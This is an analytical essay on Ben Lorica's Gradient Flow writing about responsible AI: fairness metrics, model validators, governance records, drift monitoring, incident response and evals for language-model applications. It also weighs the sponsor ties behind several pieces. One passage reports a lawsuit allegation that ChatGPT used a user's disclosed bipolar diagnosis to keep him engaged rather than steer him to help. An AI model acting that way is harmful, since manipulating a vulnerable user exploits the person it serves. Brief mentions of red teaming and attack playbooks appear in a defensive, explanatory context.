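# Ben Lorica's Gradient Flow writing on responsible AI tools and model governance

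## Who Ben Lorica is and why he argued that accuracy is not enough

Ben Lorica is a data scientist, editor and conference organiser who writes about artificial intelligence for the engineers and technical managers who build products with it. In the late 2010s he was chief data scientist at O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books and training. According to TWIML AI's *Global AI Trends with Ben Lorica* (2017), he was also responsible for the content of seven O'Reilly conferences a year, including Strata Data, a large meeting for people who work with data in companies. He now edits Gradient Flow, a newsletter on data and AI, and hosts The Data Exchange, an interview podcast that began in 2019 and had reached 371 episodes by May 2026. Much of his advice comes from conversations with researchers and with the founders of companies that sell tools to his readers.

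Those companies are one reason to know how the newsletter makes money. Lorica asks readers to become paid supporters, as in the 2026 issue *What Workday, OpenAI, and a German court have in common*. Gradient Flow also sells original content and consulting services, according to its *About* page, and receives money from sponsors. Lorica advises and invests in technology companies, which he lists on Gradient Flow's *Disclosure* page.

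Gradient Flow's *Statement of Editorial Independence* promises to keep editorial decisions "completely separate from our commercial interests". The newsletter claims full authority over what it publishes, including work by outside writers, and says its technical and business judgments do not depend on sponsors' support. It also promises to avoid favouritism and conflicts of interest. Readers cannot check these promises from outside. The statement does not bar coverage of sponsors or companies that Lorica advises, so the commercial ties have to be examined article by article.

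### Three terms

*Responsible AI* is the aim of making AI systems fair, private, secure, reliable, transparent and accountable, as well as accurate. A model is a program that has learned from data to predict or generate something. *Model governance* means the records, permissions, approvals and assigned responsibilities an organisation uses to control its models. *MLOps* (machine-learning operations) covers the tools and routines for deploying, running and updating models.

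Suppose a bank builds a model to score loan applications. Responsible AI includes the aim that the model should not reject creditworthy people because of their neighbourhood. Governance determines who must approve the model before it goes live and who is accountable for it afterwards. MLOps covers deploying the approved version and withdrawing it if necessary. The three depend on one another. A rule that only approved models may run has little effect unless the deployment software checks for approval, and the bank must still decide what approval should require.

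### The 2018 keynote

Lorica made his general case in *Managing risk in machine learning*, a ten-minute keynote at Strata in New York on 12 September 2018. O'Reilly published a written version that November, which is also on Gradient Flow. An O'Reilly survey with more than 11,000 respondents had found many companies still in the early stages of deploying machine learning, so most of his audience was about to face problems that don't arise in a prototype.

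A team training a model normally picks a number to improve, either statistical, such as the share of predictions that are correct, or commercial, such as sales per visitor. Lorica argued that improving such numbers "alone will not suffice" once models are used in the real world. Credit scoring and health care need models that somebody can explain. In medicine and self-driving cars, safety and a sound estimate of the model's error matter most. An average can also hide that a model which is right 95% of the time makes most of its errors about the same small group of people. Lorica gave no example of an accurate model that did harm, so his argument rests on the requirements of particular fields. That was probably enough for many of his listeners, since a lender that cannot explain a refusal has a problem however accurate its model is.

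Lorica could point to software for protecting privacy. In federated learning, each phone or hospital trains a model on its own data and sends only changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. Google already used this in production, but Lorica thought other companies still lacked accessible tools. Differential privacy adds random noise during model building, so that the result is nearly the same whether or not the data include any one person. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data. Open-source libraries for it existed, but speed was the obstacle. He also mentioned secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. All of these tools were immature in 2018, but a team could at least hope to install them, and Lorica argued that fairness was different in this respect.

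### Three measures of fairness

Lorica took his account of fairness from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel of Stanford, whom he interviewed for his podcast. They sort the many mathematical definitions of a fair model into three groups.

*Anti-classification* means leaving protected attributes such as race or gender, and stand-ins for them, out of the model, so that two people who differ only in gender get the same decision. This can do damage. Corbett-Davies and Goel looked at defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a tool called COMPAS had scored from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, without regard to gender. Fewer than half of the women who scored seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A court that relied on the score would detain women who were less likely to reoffend than the men it released.

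*Classification parity* means that some measure of error is the same for every group. The most debated measure is the false positive rate, which for a lender is the percentage of applicants in a group who would have repaid that the lender refuses. *Calibration* means that a score has the same meaning for every group. One in ten applicants with a 10% score defaults, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | s, g) = P(Y = 1 | s), where Y = 1 means a default, s is the score and g is the group.

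Journalists at ProPublica had reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. Its developers answered that its predictions were equally reliable for both. Both claims could be true, because a model can be calibrated and still have unequal error rates. In an invented example, a lender gives every applicant a risk of either 60% or 20% and refuses everyone at 60%.

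| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| At 60% risk, refused | 50 (30 would default, 20 would repay) | 20 (12 would default, 8 would repay) |
| At 20% risk, accepted | 50 (10 default, 40 repay) | 80 (16 default, 64 repay) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60, or 33% | 8 of 72, or 11% |
| False negative rate (defaulters accepted) | 10 of 40, or 25% | 16 of 28, or 57% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers default in both groups. Yet a reliable applicant in group A is three times as likely to be refused as one in group B, even though the lender applies the same rule to everyone. Group A has more people above the cut-off, so more of its reliable applicants are refused. To lower group A's refusal rate for reliable applicants to 11% by changing decisions in that group alone, the lender would have to accept about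 33 of the group's 50 high-risk applicants, 20 of whom would default, while still refusing people in group B with the same scores.

This conflict arises whenever the groups have different underlying rates of default and the model predicts imperfectly. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated model can equalise only one kind of error across groups at a time. They found that even then, no method does better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions.

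How troubling this is depends on whether unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues on philosophical grounds that they are not, and that equal rates are no indication of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel reach a similar view on statistical grounds. They take discrimination to depend on whether the same standard applies to everyone at the cut-off, whereas the false positive rate also depends on how many people in a group lie well above or below it. In the Broward data, rearrest rates for violent offences were 21% among black defendants and 12% among white defendants. If 25% were the right level of risk at which to detain someone, equalising false positive rates would mean detaining white defendants at 17% and black defendants at 31%. The rates could also be equalised in a way that no fairness test should encourage, by discarding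 information about black defendants until their scores were barely better than chance.

Calibration does not guarantee fairness either. A bank could score applicants by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white residents of each postcode default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still refuse nearly all black applicants because they live in poorer districts.

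Lorica therefore concluded that no procedure can give a company's algorithm "a clean bill of health". In his view, data scientists must examine the data and its underlying distributions, and work with experts in the field who can assess the model as a whole. He also cited Berkeley researchers' point that fairness involves long-term outcomes, which a test on the day of release cannot capture.

Lorica's conclusion holds, though he left out half of what his source recommends. Corbett-Davies and Goel also propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as the data allow, then treating people of similar risk alike. On that view, much of fairness is accuracy, which fits awkwardly with a talk about the limits of accuracy. The bank that uses postcodes, for example, discriminates by being less accurate than it could be.

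Lorica's position is still defensible because a model can be accurate about the wrong thing. Courts have records of arrests, which are an imperfect guide to crimes. Where police arrest black people more often for the same minor offence, a model can predict arrests very well and still overstate how likely black defendants are to offend. Somebody must also choose the cut-off for detention, which depends on a value judgement that data can't settle. If preventing a violent crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the right cut-off is a 50% risk; if it does four times as much, the right cut-off is 25%. The Stanford authors also accept that a single cut-off may be wrong when a decision affects many people besides the person being judged. These are better reasons for human judgement than Lorica had time to give in his keynote.

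### Validators

Human judgement is a weak safeguard if the only people judging a model are those who built it and want it released. Lorica took his answer from *Beyond Explainability* (Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, and Immuta, a company that sells data-management software. The paper's central idea comes from banking, where the US Federal Reserve, in a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7, asks for "effective challenge" to a model as a separate step from developing it.

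In the white paper's scheme, the builders first write down the model's objectives and assumptions, including the outcomes they want to avoid. Validators, who are data scientists from outside the project, then review the data, methods and documentation, while legal staff review the legal risk. After that, another group audits the model at least every six months. The depth of review should depend on the stakes, so a model that recommends films gets a lighter check than one that affects patients' health. The white paper cautions against having executive committees examine every model, because this slows production, and recommends that they design the review process instead. Like Lorica, it holds that no one can ever certify a model as free from risk.

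Lorica adopted the validator's role but changed it somewhat. Burt and colleagues have validators concentrate on technical accuracy, assign legal risk to governance staff, and expect everyone to test for bias. Lorica wanted validators to evaluate explainability, privacy and fairness. This better fits his argument that accuracy is not enough, but it leaves value judgments to data scientists, who have no special training in making them. He seems to have recognized this problem, since he also wanted legal, compliance and security staff to work more closely with the technical teams.

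The validators' independence is also limited. They work for the same employer as the builders, and the white paper recommends that they build models on other projects so that expertise spreads. Colleagues who will soon review each other's work have some reason to be lenient. Much therefore depends on whether the auditors have the authority to pull a model from service, a question that appears near the end of the white paper's checklist. The white paper supports the scheme with a precedent from banking and a plausible argument, but it reports no test of the scheme and gives no figures on whether models that pass through validators do less harm.

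The white paper's first author, Andrew Burt, was then Immuta's chief privacy officer, and Lorica has continued to cover his work. They first discussed the proposals in June 2018 on an O'Reilly podcast episode, *Managing risk in machine learning models*, where Burt complained that lawyers and data scientists lived in separate worlds with competing objectives. Burt had co-founded a law firm for AI risk by the time of another episode, *Identifying and mitigating liabilities and risks associated with AI* (2020). IAPP's *Luminos.AI wants to take on your AI management woes* recounts how he later turned the methods of a firm called Luminos.Law into software and started Luminos.AI to sell it.

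In June 2024 Lorica and Burt co-wrote *What is an AI Alignment Platform?*, an article that promotes the Luminos product. It appeared first on the company's site and then as an issue of Gradient Flow, with a line at the end giving its origin. The 2026 issue about Workday and OpenAI draws on another conversation with Burt, this time about Luminos's method for testing AI systems. Lorica identifies Burt as the company's chief executive but does not mention having advised Luminos.Law, a past role listed on the Gradient Flow disclosure page. The case for validators predates Luminos and is independent of it, but Lorica's endorsement of Burt's ideas in the later pieces probably should not count as independent support for them.

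## Keeping records of models, monitoring them and responding to failures

Suppose the bank's validators have approved its loan model and the bank has deployed it. A year later, a refused applicant complains. Someone has to find out which version scored the application, what the bank knew about that version and who approved its release, which is very hard if nobody kept records at the time.

### What an auditor needs

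*What are model governance and model operations?*, which Lorica, Harish Doddi and David Talby published with O'Reilly on 19 June 2019, lists the records a company should keep. Doddi had a commercial interest in the subject because he had co-founded Datatron, a startup that helped companies run their models, as The Data Exchange's *Understanding machine learning model governance* (2020) mentions. Talby was chief technology officer of Pacific AI, which did data science for health-care companies. The Gradient Flow copy of the article gives their names but not their companies.

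| Record | What an auditor of the loan model can establish |
|---|---|
| Access rights: who may read or change each model | Whether someone without permission could have altered it |
| Catalogue of models, with dates of training, testing and deployment | Which model was in use on the day of the refusal, and whether the bank had tested it by then |
| Catalogue of validation data and accuracy results | How good the evidence was at approval, and whether the test cases resembled the bank's real applicants |
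| Versions of models, inputs and data | Whether the bank can rebuild the model behind the refusal, or return to the one before it |
| Metadata and files for a full audit trail | The order of events, without relying on anyone's memory |
| Names of the approver, the people who receive alerts and the person responsible | Who accepted the risk, and who should have acted when accuracy fell |
| Dashboard with separate views for engineers, operations staff and business owners | Whether each group could have seen the problem |

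Lorica and his O'Reilly colleague Mike Loukides had published a shorter list a few months earlier, without the rows on validation data and versions. Those rows matter in a dispute because, without them, an auditor can learn that a bank tested a loan model but not whether it tested the version that rejected a particular applicant.

The longer list includes the approver's name, but this does not show that the approver read the test results. The list also does not explicitly include a log of individual decisions, although "a full audit trail" presumably contains one.

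A month later, *Managing machine learning in the enterprise*, by Lorica, Doddi and Talby, drew lessons from SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve letter behind the idea of validators. It is Lorica's fullest treatment of written documentation. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve asked banks to catalogue live models, retired models and models still in development. Documentation had to be detailed enough for an outsider to understand how a model works, its limitations and its main assumptions. Banks also had to consider how models depend on one another. If the loan model uses income estimates from a second model, an error in those estimates can cause refusals that look like the loan model's fault. Lorica and his colleagues thought that the early governance tools would need additions to help people write documentation of this quality.

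Outside banking, a common form for such documentation is the model card. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, says in *AI System Disclosures* that a card describes a model's intended uses and predictable misuses, its performance for different groups, and its training and evaluation data. Writing cards takes time. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of 59 publications on documenting datasets, found that designers of documentation schemes often left the value of documentation vague, did not address the labour it demands and put off connecting it to existing systems. Those findings favour Lorica's approach, in which software collects much of the record as people work.

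A bank that buys a model can document only what the supplier reveals, and suppliers of the largest models now reveal less than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports an average company score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of that drop may come from new indicators and newly included companies.

US regulators have since loosened the rules that Lorica presented as an example to follow. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still recommends documentation and describes a model inventory as common practice, but regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it applies to a statistical loan model but not to a chatbot that explains why a loan was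 refused. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time, in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks still have reason to keep records, since they may have to defend a loan refusal in court.

### Why accuracy falls after release

Records describe the model the bank approved. That model's accuracy can change even if nobody alters it, and Lorica and colleagues named three common causes.

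*Concept drift* is their term for a model's loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from those in its training data. A loan model trained in good years will underestimate defaults in a recession. Many statisticians use the term more narrowly, for a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, and call a change in the inputs alone data drift.

*Locality* means that a model works less well in a new place, or for a new group of customers, than it did where the company trained it. An overall average can hide this. Suppose a system serves 9,000 users in its home market at 94% accuracy and 1,000 users in a new market at 74%. Its overall accuracy is 92%. If the company has set an alert for overall accuracy below 90%, accuracy in the new market can fall to 54% without triggering the alert.

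Lorica and colleagues therefore recommended measuring accuracy separately by customer, place and demographic group. They did not discuss how imprecise these measurements are for small groups. A measured accuracy of 74% has a margin of error of about three percentage points with 1,000 users and about 12 points with 50. A company that tracks hundreds of small groups will get many false alarms, so it has to decide in advance which groups matter enough to monitor and how long to collect data before acting.

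The third cause is poor *data quality*, particularly when the meaning of the data changes in a way that ordinary checks miss. For example, if the bank redesigns its application form to ask for monthly instead of yearly income, applicants will appear to earn a twelfth of their actual income. A check for missing or malformed values won't catch this, because every entry is still a valid number.

The three causes need different remedies. Retraining on recent data may help with drift, and a new market may need local data or a separate model. The bank has to fix the income error in the form or the software behind it before retraining, because otherwise it would build the mistake into the next model.

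### Testing a challenger

When the bank does build a replacement, it needs to know whether the new model is better in use as well as on old data. Lorica and colleagues described systems that compare an "incumbent" model with "challengers". In a *dark launch*, both models score the same live applications, but the bank uses only the incumbent's scores to make decisions, so customers aren't exposed to the risk of an untried model. The bank later compares both sets of scores with what happened.

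In lending, this method can't show whether applicants the incumbent model refuses would have repaid. Suppose the challenger would accept 50 such people. They may be the main reason to switch models, but the bank doesn't lend to them, so it can't learn whether they would have repaid. To find out, it eventually has to lend to a few such applicants and wait to see whether they repay.

A limited live trial of this kind, known as a canary process, is one of the 28 tests in a checklist from Google. Breck, Cai and colleagues published it in *The ML Test Score* (2017), drawing on Google's experience with production systems. It has four groups of seven:

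- **Data:** privacy controls, for example, and whether each input is worth its cost.
- **Model development:** whether a simpler model would do, and how accuracy holds up on important slices of the data.
- **Infrastructure:** whether engineers can reproduce the training and quickly return to an earlier version.
- **Monitoring:** whether the model has gone stale, and whether the live software calculates inputs in the same way as the training software.

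*Project smells* (2022) explains that a team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team can't make up for neglected monitoring with more work on data. If the bank automated all 21 tests in the first three groups but did only two monitoring tests, both by hand, its totals would be 7, 7, 7 and 1, and its score would be 1. Breck and colleagues considered a score between 3 and 5 strong enough for critical systems.

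Lorica and colleagues wrote in 2019 that few teams, if any, had checklists as extensive as Google's. They gave no survey figures, but the claim is plausible for a field they called "nascent". The checklist is also a standard to aim at. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how teams turn prototypes into working systems, distinguishes what Breck and colleagues prescribe from what practitioners do.

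### Alert, cause and recovery

Lorica returned to monitoring in 2021 in *Model Monitoring Enables Robust Machine Learning Applications*, written with the data scientist Paco Nathan. The article begins with the difficulty of knowing whether a model is right. To measure accuracy, a company needs *ground truth*, the correct answers against which to check predictions. Human labels can contain mistakes, matters of opinion or bias. A bank also has to wait for the correct answers, because a borrower may take two years to default, and by then the model has scored thousands of other people.

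In the meantime the bank can watch the inputs. Lorica and Nathan give no formula, but lenders have long used one called the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of applicants in income band i when the bank trained the model, and aᵢ is the share now. If the low, middle and high bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants and now hold 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is a small change. But if a recession makes the same kinds of applicant default more often, the index stays at zero even though the model's predictions get worse. Watching inputs can give an early warning of some problems, but the bank still has to check repayments when they come in.

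Lorica and Nathan also argued that no single set of measures suits every model. *Recall* is the share of real cases that a model catches, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. A hospital screening for a deadly infection may accept many false alarms to get high recall. A bank loses good customers if it refuses every doubtful applicant, so it also has to consider precision. Companies must also account for business measures, legal requirements and any promises they have made about fairness or privacy, so someone who knows the field has to help choose the measures.

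When a measure crosses its limit, an alert should quickly reach the people responsible. They should then look for the root cause, which is often a broken data pipeline rather than the model. This can be slow when one team trained the model and another runs it. Finally, they should restore service by retraining the model, going back to an older one or temporarily withholding predictions.

Lorica and Nathan wanted software to do some of this recovery automatically, including retraining. That fits poorly with the 2019 list, which includes the question of who approved each model for release. The July 2019 article contains a possible answer in a US Food and Drug Administration proposal for medical software that changes after approval. The agency would approve the first version and then require monitoring, without approving every later change. A bank could similarly have a named person approve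 in advance which changes the software may make by itself.

The article offers little evidence that models decay. Lorica and Nathan report that engineers at John Snow Labs, a health-care AI company, saw a model for predicting hospital readmissions deteriorate sharply within two to three months of deployment. They also say that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, left the market after it degraded so far that it suggested unsafe treatments. They give no accuracy figures for either. Without evidence that Watson's advice was once better, the system could equally have been unsafe from the start, which would be a failure of testing before release. Monitoring might have caught both problems, but only the readmission model, as they describe it, is an example of decay.

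### One platform or several tools

The article was a collaboration with Verta, a startup that sold tools for managing models, as disclosed in a note at the end. It quotes Verta's chief executive, Manasi Vartak, who says that models "begin to degrade the moment they get deployed", even those built on unchanging data such as photographs, because they are given new examples. This confuses degrading over time with doing worse on new examples than in tests. The second is common, but the gap can be there on the first day and need not grow. Vartak's practical advice, to assume that a model will fail and have a "Plan B", is sound whether or not models degrade.

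Lorica and Nathan conclude that companies need a single "holistic" platform that includes monitoring, "as opposed to stitching together disparate components". Verta sold this kind of product. The main reason they give is a good one. Someone investigating a fall in accuracy needs the training data, past experiments and model versions, and will lose time if these sit in unconnected systems.

Two years earlier, in 2019, Lorica had stressed the opposite virtue. The tools available then were partial: MLflow tracked experiments, Google's TFX worked mainly with a single machine-learning library, and SAS Model Manager focused on one company's modelling tools. In *Specialized tools for machine learning development and model governance are becoming essential*, Lorica and Loukides credited MLflow's success to letting users connect their favourite libraries and use any or all of its three components.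 More than 200 companies were using it within about ten months. The article disclosed that Lorica advised Databricks, which created MLflow. Each piece therefore praised the design of a company he had a tie to, though both designs have advantages.

The argument for integration supports connected records more than a single supplier. If every tool uses the same identifier for a model version and can export its logs, an investigator can follow a fault from one tool to the next. The bank can then replace a poor monitoring tool without moving everything else, and can have people outside the development team run the monitoring. Building those connections takes engineers, however, and a small firm with three models may sensibly pay a supplier to do it. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) suggests judging a platform by how much organisational friction it removes, which is a more useful test for buyers than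 completeness. Lorica and Nathan do not compare companies that chose a single platform with companies that did not, so their general preference for one remains unproven.

### When the model fails

Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response* (2024) is devoted to the third stage, recovery. Lorica wrote it after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines and banks around the world. He based much of it on a podcast conversation with Andrew Burt, whose companies sold help with such problems.

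Lorica mainly contrasts AI failures with cybersecurity, where teams typically look for an intruder and remove them. An AI system can discriminate, reveal private data or invent facts without an intruder. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a finding from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. The figure doesn't independently confirm Burt's view, because In-Q-Tel did the analysis with BNH.ai, a law firm that Burt co-founded. The data also predate the wide use of language models, which gave attackers new openings.

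Ordinary software can also fail without an attacker, as the CrowdStrike outage shows, so the lack of one does not set AI apart. The article's other two distinctions, that AI failures can be harder to notice and slower to diagnose, are more useful. A computer that crashes is plainly broken, but a biased loan model keeps producing plausible scores, and Lorica notes that many companies learn of AI failures from social media. Finding the cause can then take weeks or months.

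Burt takes the six phases of his plan from conventional incident response. In *preparation*, the bank decides what counts as an incident, for example a certain gap in refusals between groups, and assigns roles to data scientists, lawyers and press officers. In *identification*, it discovers that an incident has occurred. *Containment* limits the harm while people investigate. *Eradication* removes the cause, *recovery* restores normal service, perhaps with new safeguards, and a final review draws *lessons*.

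Burt puts most weight on containment, and simple arithmetic supports this. If the bank wrongly refuses 25 people a day and takes four weeks to find the fault, it will harm 700 people unless it acts sooner. He recommends deciding beforehand whether to change the model's behaviour, return to a backup or switch off a function. Brennen likewise wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment.

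The choice of plan depends on the fault, however. If the new application form is sending monthly incomes, the backup model will receive the same wrong numbers and refuse the same people. If the bank has enough loan officers, it would do better to send them the applications until it has repaired the form. A containment plan therefore needs more than one option, and someone should try each one before a failure occurs.

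Lorica's own recommendations include releasing updates in stages, which follows directly from the CrowdStrike case. He also warns against relying on single vendors for critical infrastructure, but then advises companies to adopt a unified "AI alignment platform", the product category that he, Burt and colleagues had promoted for Luminos that June. A company could reduce the conflict between these two pieces of advice by keeping copies of its records, and a way to shut down its models, outside the platform, but he does not discuss this.

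### What the industry has since written down

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, has since turned much of this advice into a detailed procedure. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) follows incident-response guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, and is free for any company to adapt. The framework starts with an inventory of live models and their owners, data and risks, similar to the catalogue Lorica and colleagues wanted in 2019.

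CoSAI is more exact about who has authority. In its sample table of roles, an "incident commander" is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. Engineers carry out the shutdown, and the commander consults the legal staff. Legal staff are accountable for public statements, which the communications team prepares. CoSAI recommends rehearsing these decisions every quarter and reviewing each incident within one to two weeks of resolving it.

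It also calls for much fuller logs, including the model's input and output text, its version, any documents it retrieved and any software tools it used. The bank can normally rerun an old loan model on the same application and get the same score. A language model may give a different answer each time, so investigators need the original output. For the same reason, CoSAI tells responders to copy the evidence before they contain the problem. Clearing a system's memory may stop the harm but also erase what investigators need to explain it.

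CoSAI's framework gives far more help with attacks than with accidents. Its summary lists drift and bias as types of incident and says companies should maintain playbooks for both, but all six worked playbooks in its library deal with attacks, such as planting false data or hiding instructions in a document. Its detailed plan covers language models, systems that retrieve documents for them, and agents. The bank can borrow the framework's roles, rules on evidence and timetable for reviews, but it will have to write its own playbook for drift in a loan model.

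## Testing language-model applications and agents

The basic tool for testing an AI system is an *eval*, a repeatable test that scores the system's outputs against a stated standard. The bank can test its loan model by comparing the model's numerical predictions with what borrowers later did and counting the errors. The chatbot that explains refusals to customers is harder to test because it produces sentences, and there is no single correct output. "Your income is too low for a loan of this size" and "You asked for more than we can lend on your income" are equally good answers, but a test that required the first wording would fail the second.

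The usual solution, as in Chain of Thought's *How do you test an AI system when the output isn't deterministic?* (2026), is to test for properties instead of exact wording. The bank would collect a few hundred customer questions and check that each reply gives a reason found in the applicant's file and doesn't promise a loan next time. Ordinary code can check that an amount in the reply matches the bank's records. Other properties need a reader, and since people are slow and expensive, companies often have a second language model do the scoring, which engineers call *LLM-as-a-judge*.

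Lorica warns in Gradient Flow's *Agent Optimization* that a model acting as judge may reward fluent writing over correct work, or favour its own style. He suggests first running code checks that need little compute, then using the judge only on what passes. The bank would also need to test its judge on replies its staff have already marked.

Evals are most useful when a team has to choose between versions of a system. Gradient Flow's *Why smarter agent architecture does not always improve results* describes a study of the instruction files that many software teams give to coding agents. (An *agent* is a language-model system that takes actions through software tools over several steps.) Files generated by a model made the agents less successful and raised costs by more than 20%, while files written by developers helped only modestly. Lorica advises teams to write evals for their own use case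 and keep only the components that improve results.

That advice carries a risk. Jackson and Khan, writing for the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, point out that a team that edits its prompts to fix particular failed tests ends up measuring memorisation. They consider it safer to switch to a stronger model or make general changes to the prompt. But a bank whose chatbot misstates the law has to fix that fault, even if the fix makes the original test less reliable. It then has to test the new version on questions the developers haven't seen.

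### What a passing score leaves out

In the 2026 issue about Workday and OpenAI, Lorica argued that evals and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) can measure a system's accuracy, reliability, speed and resistance to attack. In his view, companies learn "almost nothing" from them about the problems that get a company into trouble after launch, which are often legal, regulatory or reputational. He supported this with three cases, which are at different legal stages in Gradient Flow's account.

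| Case | Legal position | A test that might have caught the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A Californian says ChatGPT used the bipolar diagnosis he had disclosed to keep him talking, when it should have steered him towards help | Allegation in a product liability suit against OpenAI | Simulated users who disclose a diagnosis and return over several sessions |
| An older applicant with a disability says Workday's hiring software used medical leave and other indirect signals to screen out the application | A US federal court let the suit proceed | Pairs of applications that differ only in a period of medical leave |
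| A company's chatbot invented a doctor's medical credentials | A German court held the company responsible | Questions about staff, with answers checked against their real qualifications |

As Lorica describes the cases, only the German one settles who is responsible. The court reasoned that a chatbot's statements are the company's own, so the company can't blame the chatbot as a separate party. A US court that lets a suit proceed has normally decided that the claims could succeed if the facts are as the plaintiff says. Workday, which supplies the software, now has to defend itself alongside the employers who use it, but the decision doesn't establish that the software discriminated. The OpenAI case is still one man's account of what happened to him.

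Lorica says these systems had "already passed whatever evals their teams ran", without naming any of the evals or reporting a score. The cases show that deployed systems can bring legal trouble, but they don't show that good evals missed the problems. The German case even counts against him, because inventing a doctor's credentials is a factual error and he says evals measure accuracy well. The Workday allegation concerns stand-ins for protected attributes, a problem Lorica discussed in 2018 and one that a careful bias test would check for.

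The OpenAI allegation fits Lorica's argument best. If the plaintiff is right, the harm built up across sessions because the system retained the user's diagnosis. Each reply might look harmless on its own, so a conventional test of single replies would miss the problem. A red team could still find it by playing a vulnerable customer instead of an attacker, so Lorica's view of red teaming seems too narrow. His practical conclusion is more moderate than his opening. He wants companies to keep their existing tests and add specific ones for legal and reputational risks, with a clear owner and continued monitoring after launch.

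### One broad question or ten narrow ones

For those added tests, Lorica turned to a white paper from Andrew Burt's company, Luminos. *A Practical Guide to AI Evals* criticises three common methods: using a single model with a single prompt to judge outputs, screening content with lightweight filters as a system generates it, and red teaming. Luminos calls their shared fault "low dimensionality", meaning that they treat a complicated risk as one general question. Its alternative, the *high-dimensional eval*, breaks each risk into many specific questions, requires the judge to explain its answers, uses several models and takes its standards from legal and compliance review.

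Lorica gives the example of an advertisement that should not manipulate people. A simple eval tests whether the ad is manipulative. A high-dimensional eval has one test for bait-and-switch pricing, another for renewal fees that the ad conceals, a third for countdown timers that are fake, and more for other tactics. If it finds the timer and the hidden fee but no bait-and-switch, the product team knows to remove the timer and disclose the fee.

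Splitting the question also makes it clearer what evidence the judge needs. A timer is fake only if the offer continues after it reaches zero. Finding a hidden fee requires comparing the ad with the terms of sale, and finding a bait-and-switch requires comparing it with the price at checkout. A model that reads only the ad can't reliably answer any of these questions, however many prompts it gets. Lawyers can help because they know which facts would make the ad unlawful. Before the white paper, Luminos had a prototype called Judicial AI. According to IAPP, it wrote out the legal standards a system had to meet and used them to train an AI judge.

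The list can also be too short. An ad that shames people for declining an offer would pass all three tests Lorica names. It makes sense to keep the broad question as well, to find tactics that nobody thought to list.

Lorica concedes that the white paper has no controlled study showing that this method beats simpler evals. He still finds the case "pretty convincing" because more tests should find more problems, and well-calibrated tests should raise fewer false alarms. Burt (2026), in *Companies Aren't Getting AI Governance Wrong. They're Building the Wrong AI Evals*, goes further and states that the method reduces both false alarms and missed problems. He gives no figures, and says that Luminos, as a startup, can't publish its proprietary techniques. Luminos has a financial interest in the method's success because it sells software that identifies which risks customers should test for and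 then runs the tests.

The first half of Lorica's reasoning is sound, but more tests normally mean more false alarms. Suppose the company runs ten tests on each ad, and each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless ads. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless ads with at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The company can reduce false flags by having two models judge each test and acting only when they agree. The chance that both wrongly flag a harmless ad on a given test is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so over ten tests about 2.5% of harmless ads get a false flag. But the judges also have to agree about real problems, so if each catches 90% of them, together they catch 81%.

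| Rule for flagging an ad | Harmless ads wrongly flagged | Chance that the relevant test catches a real problem |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40% | 90% |
| Two judges agree, errors independent | 2.5% | 81% |
| Two judges agree, errors correlated at 0.5 | 23% | 85.5% |
| Two judges agree, errors identical | 40% | 90% |
| Either judge is enough, errors independent | 64% | 99% |

If 100 of 1,000 ads each use one forbidden tactic, a single judge would send staff to investigate about 361 harmless ads and would miss 10 of the bad ones. Two independent judges that must agree would reduce the false alarms to 22 but miss 19 bad ads. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed problem does. Lorica doesn't say how a company should combine the judges' answers, although using "several models" can greatly reduce or greatly increase false alarms depending on the method.

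The two judges are unlikely to make independent errors, because models that learned from similar text and receive the same instructions will often be wrong about the same ads. When they are, the second judge adds little. Lorica observes that Claude tends to flag too much and other models too little, but a difference in strictness isn't enough to make a second judge useful. If the strict judge flags everything the lenient one does and more, requiring both to agree gives the same results as using the lenient judge alone.

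The method could still reduce false alarms if narrow questions are easier to answer. With a 1% error rate per test, ten independent tests would wrongly flag fewer than 10% of harmless ads, which may well be fewer than one vague question would flag. A company could compare the two approaches by having its lawyers label a few hundred ads and running both kinds of eval on them. The method is a sensible way to design tests, but neither Burt nor Lorica reports such a comparison, so its effect on error rates remains unknown.

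### The database that stored nothing

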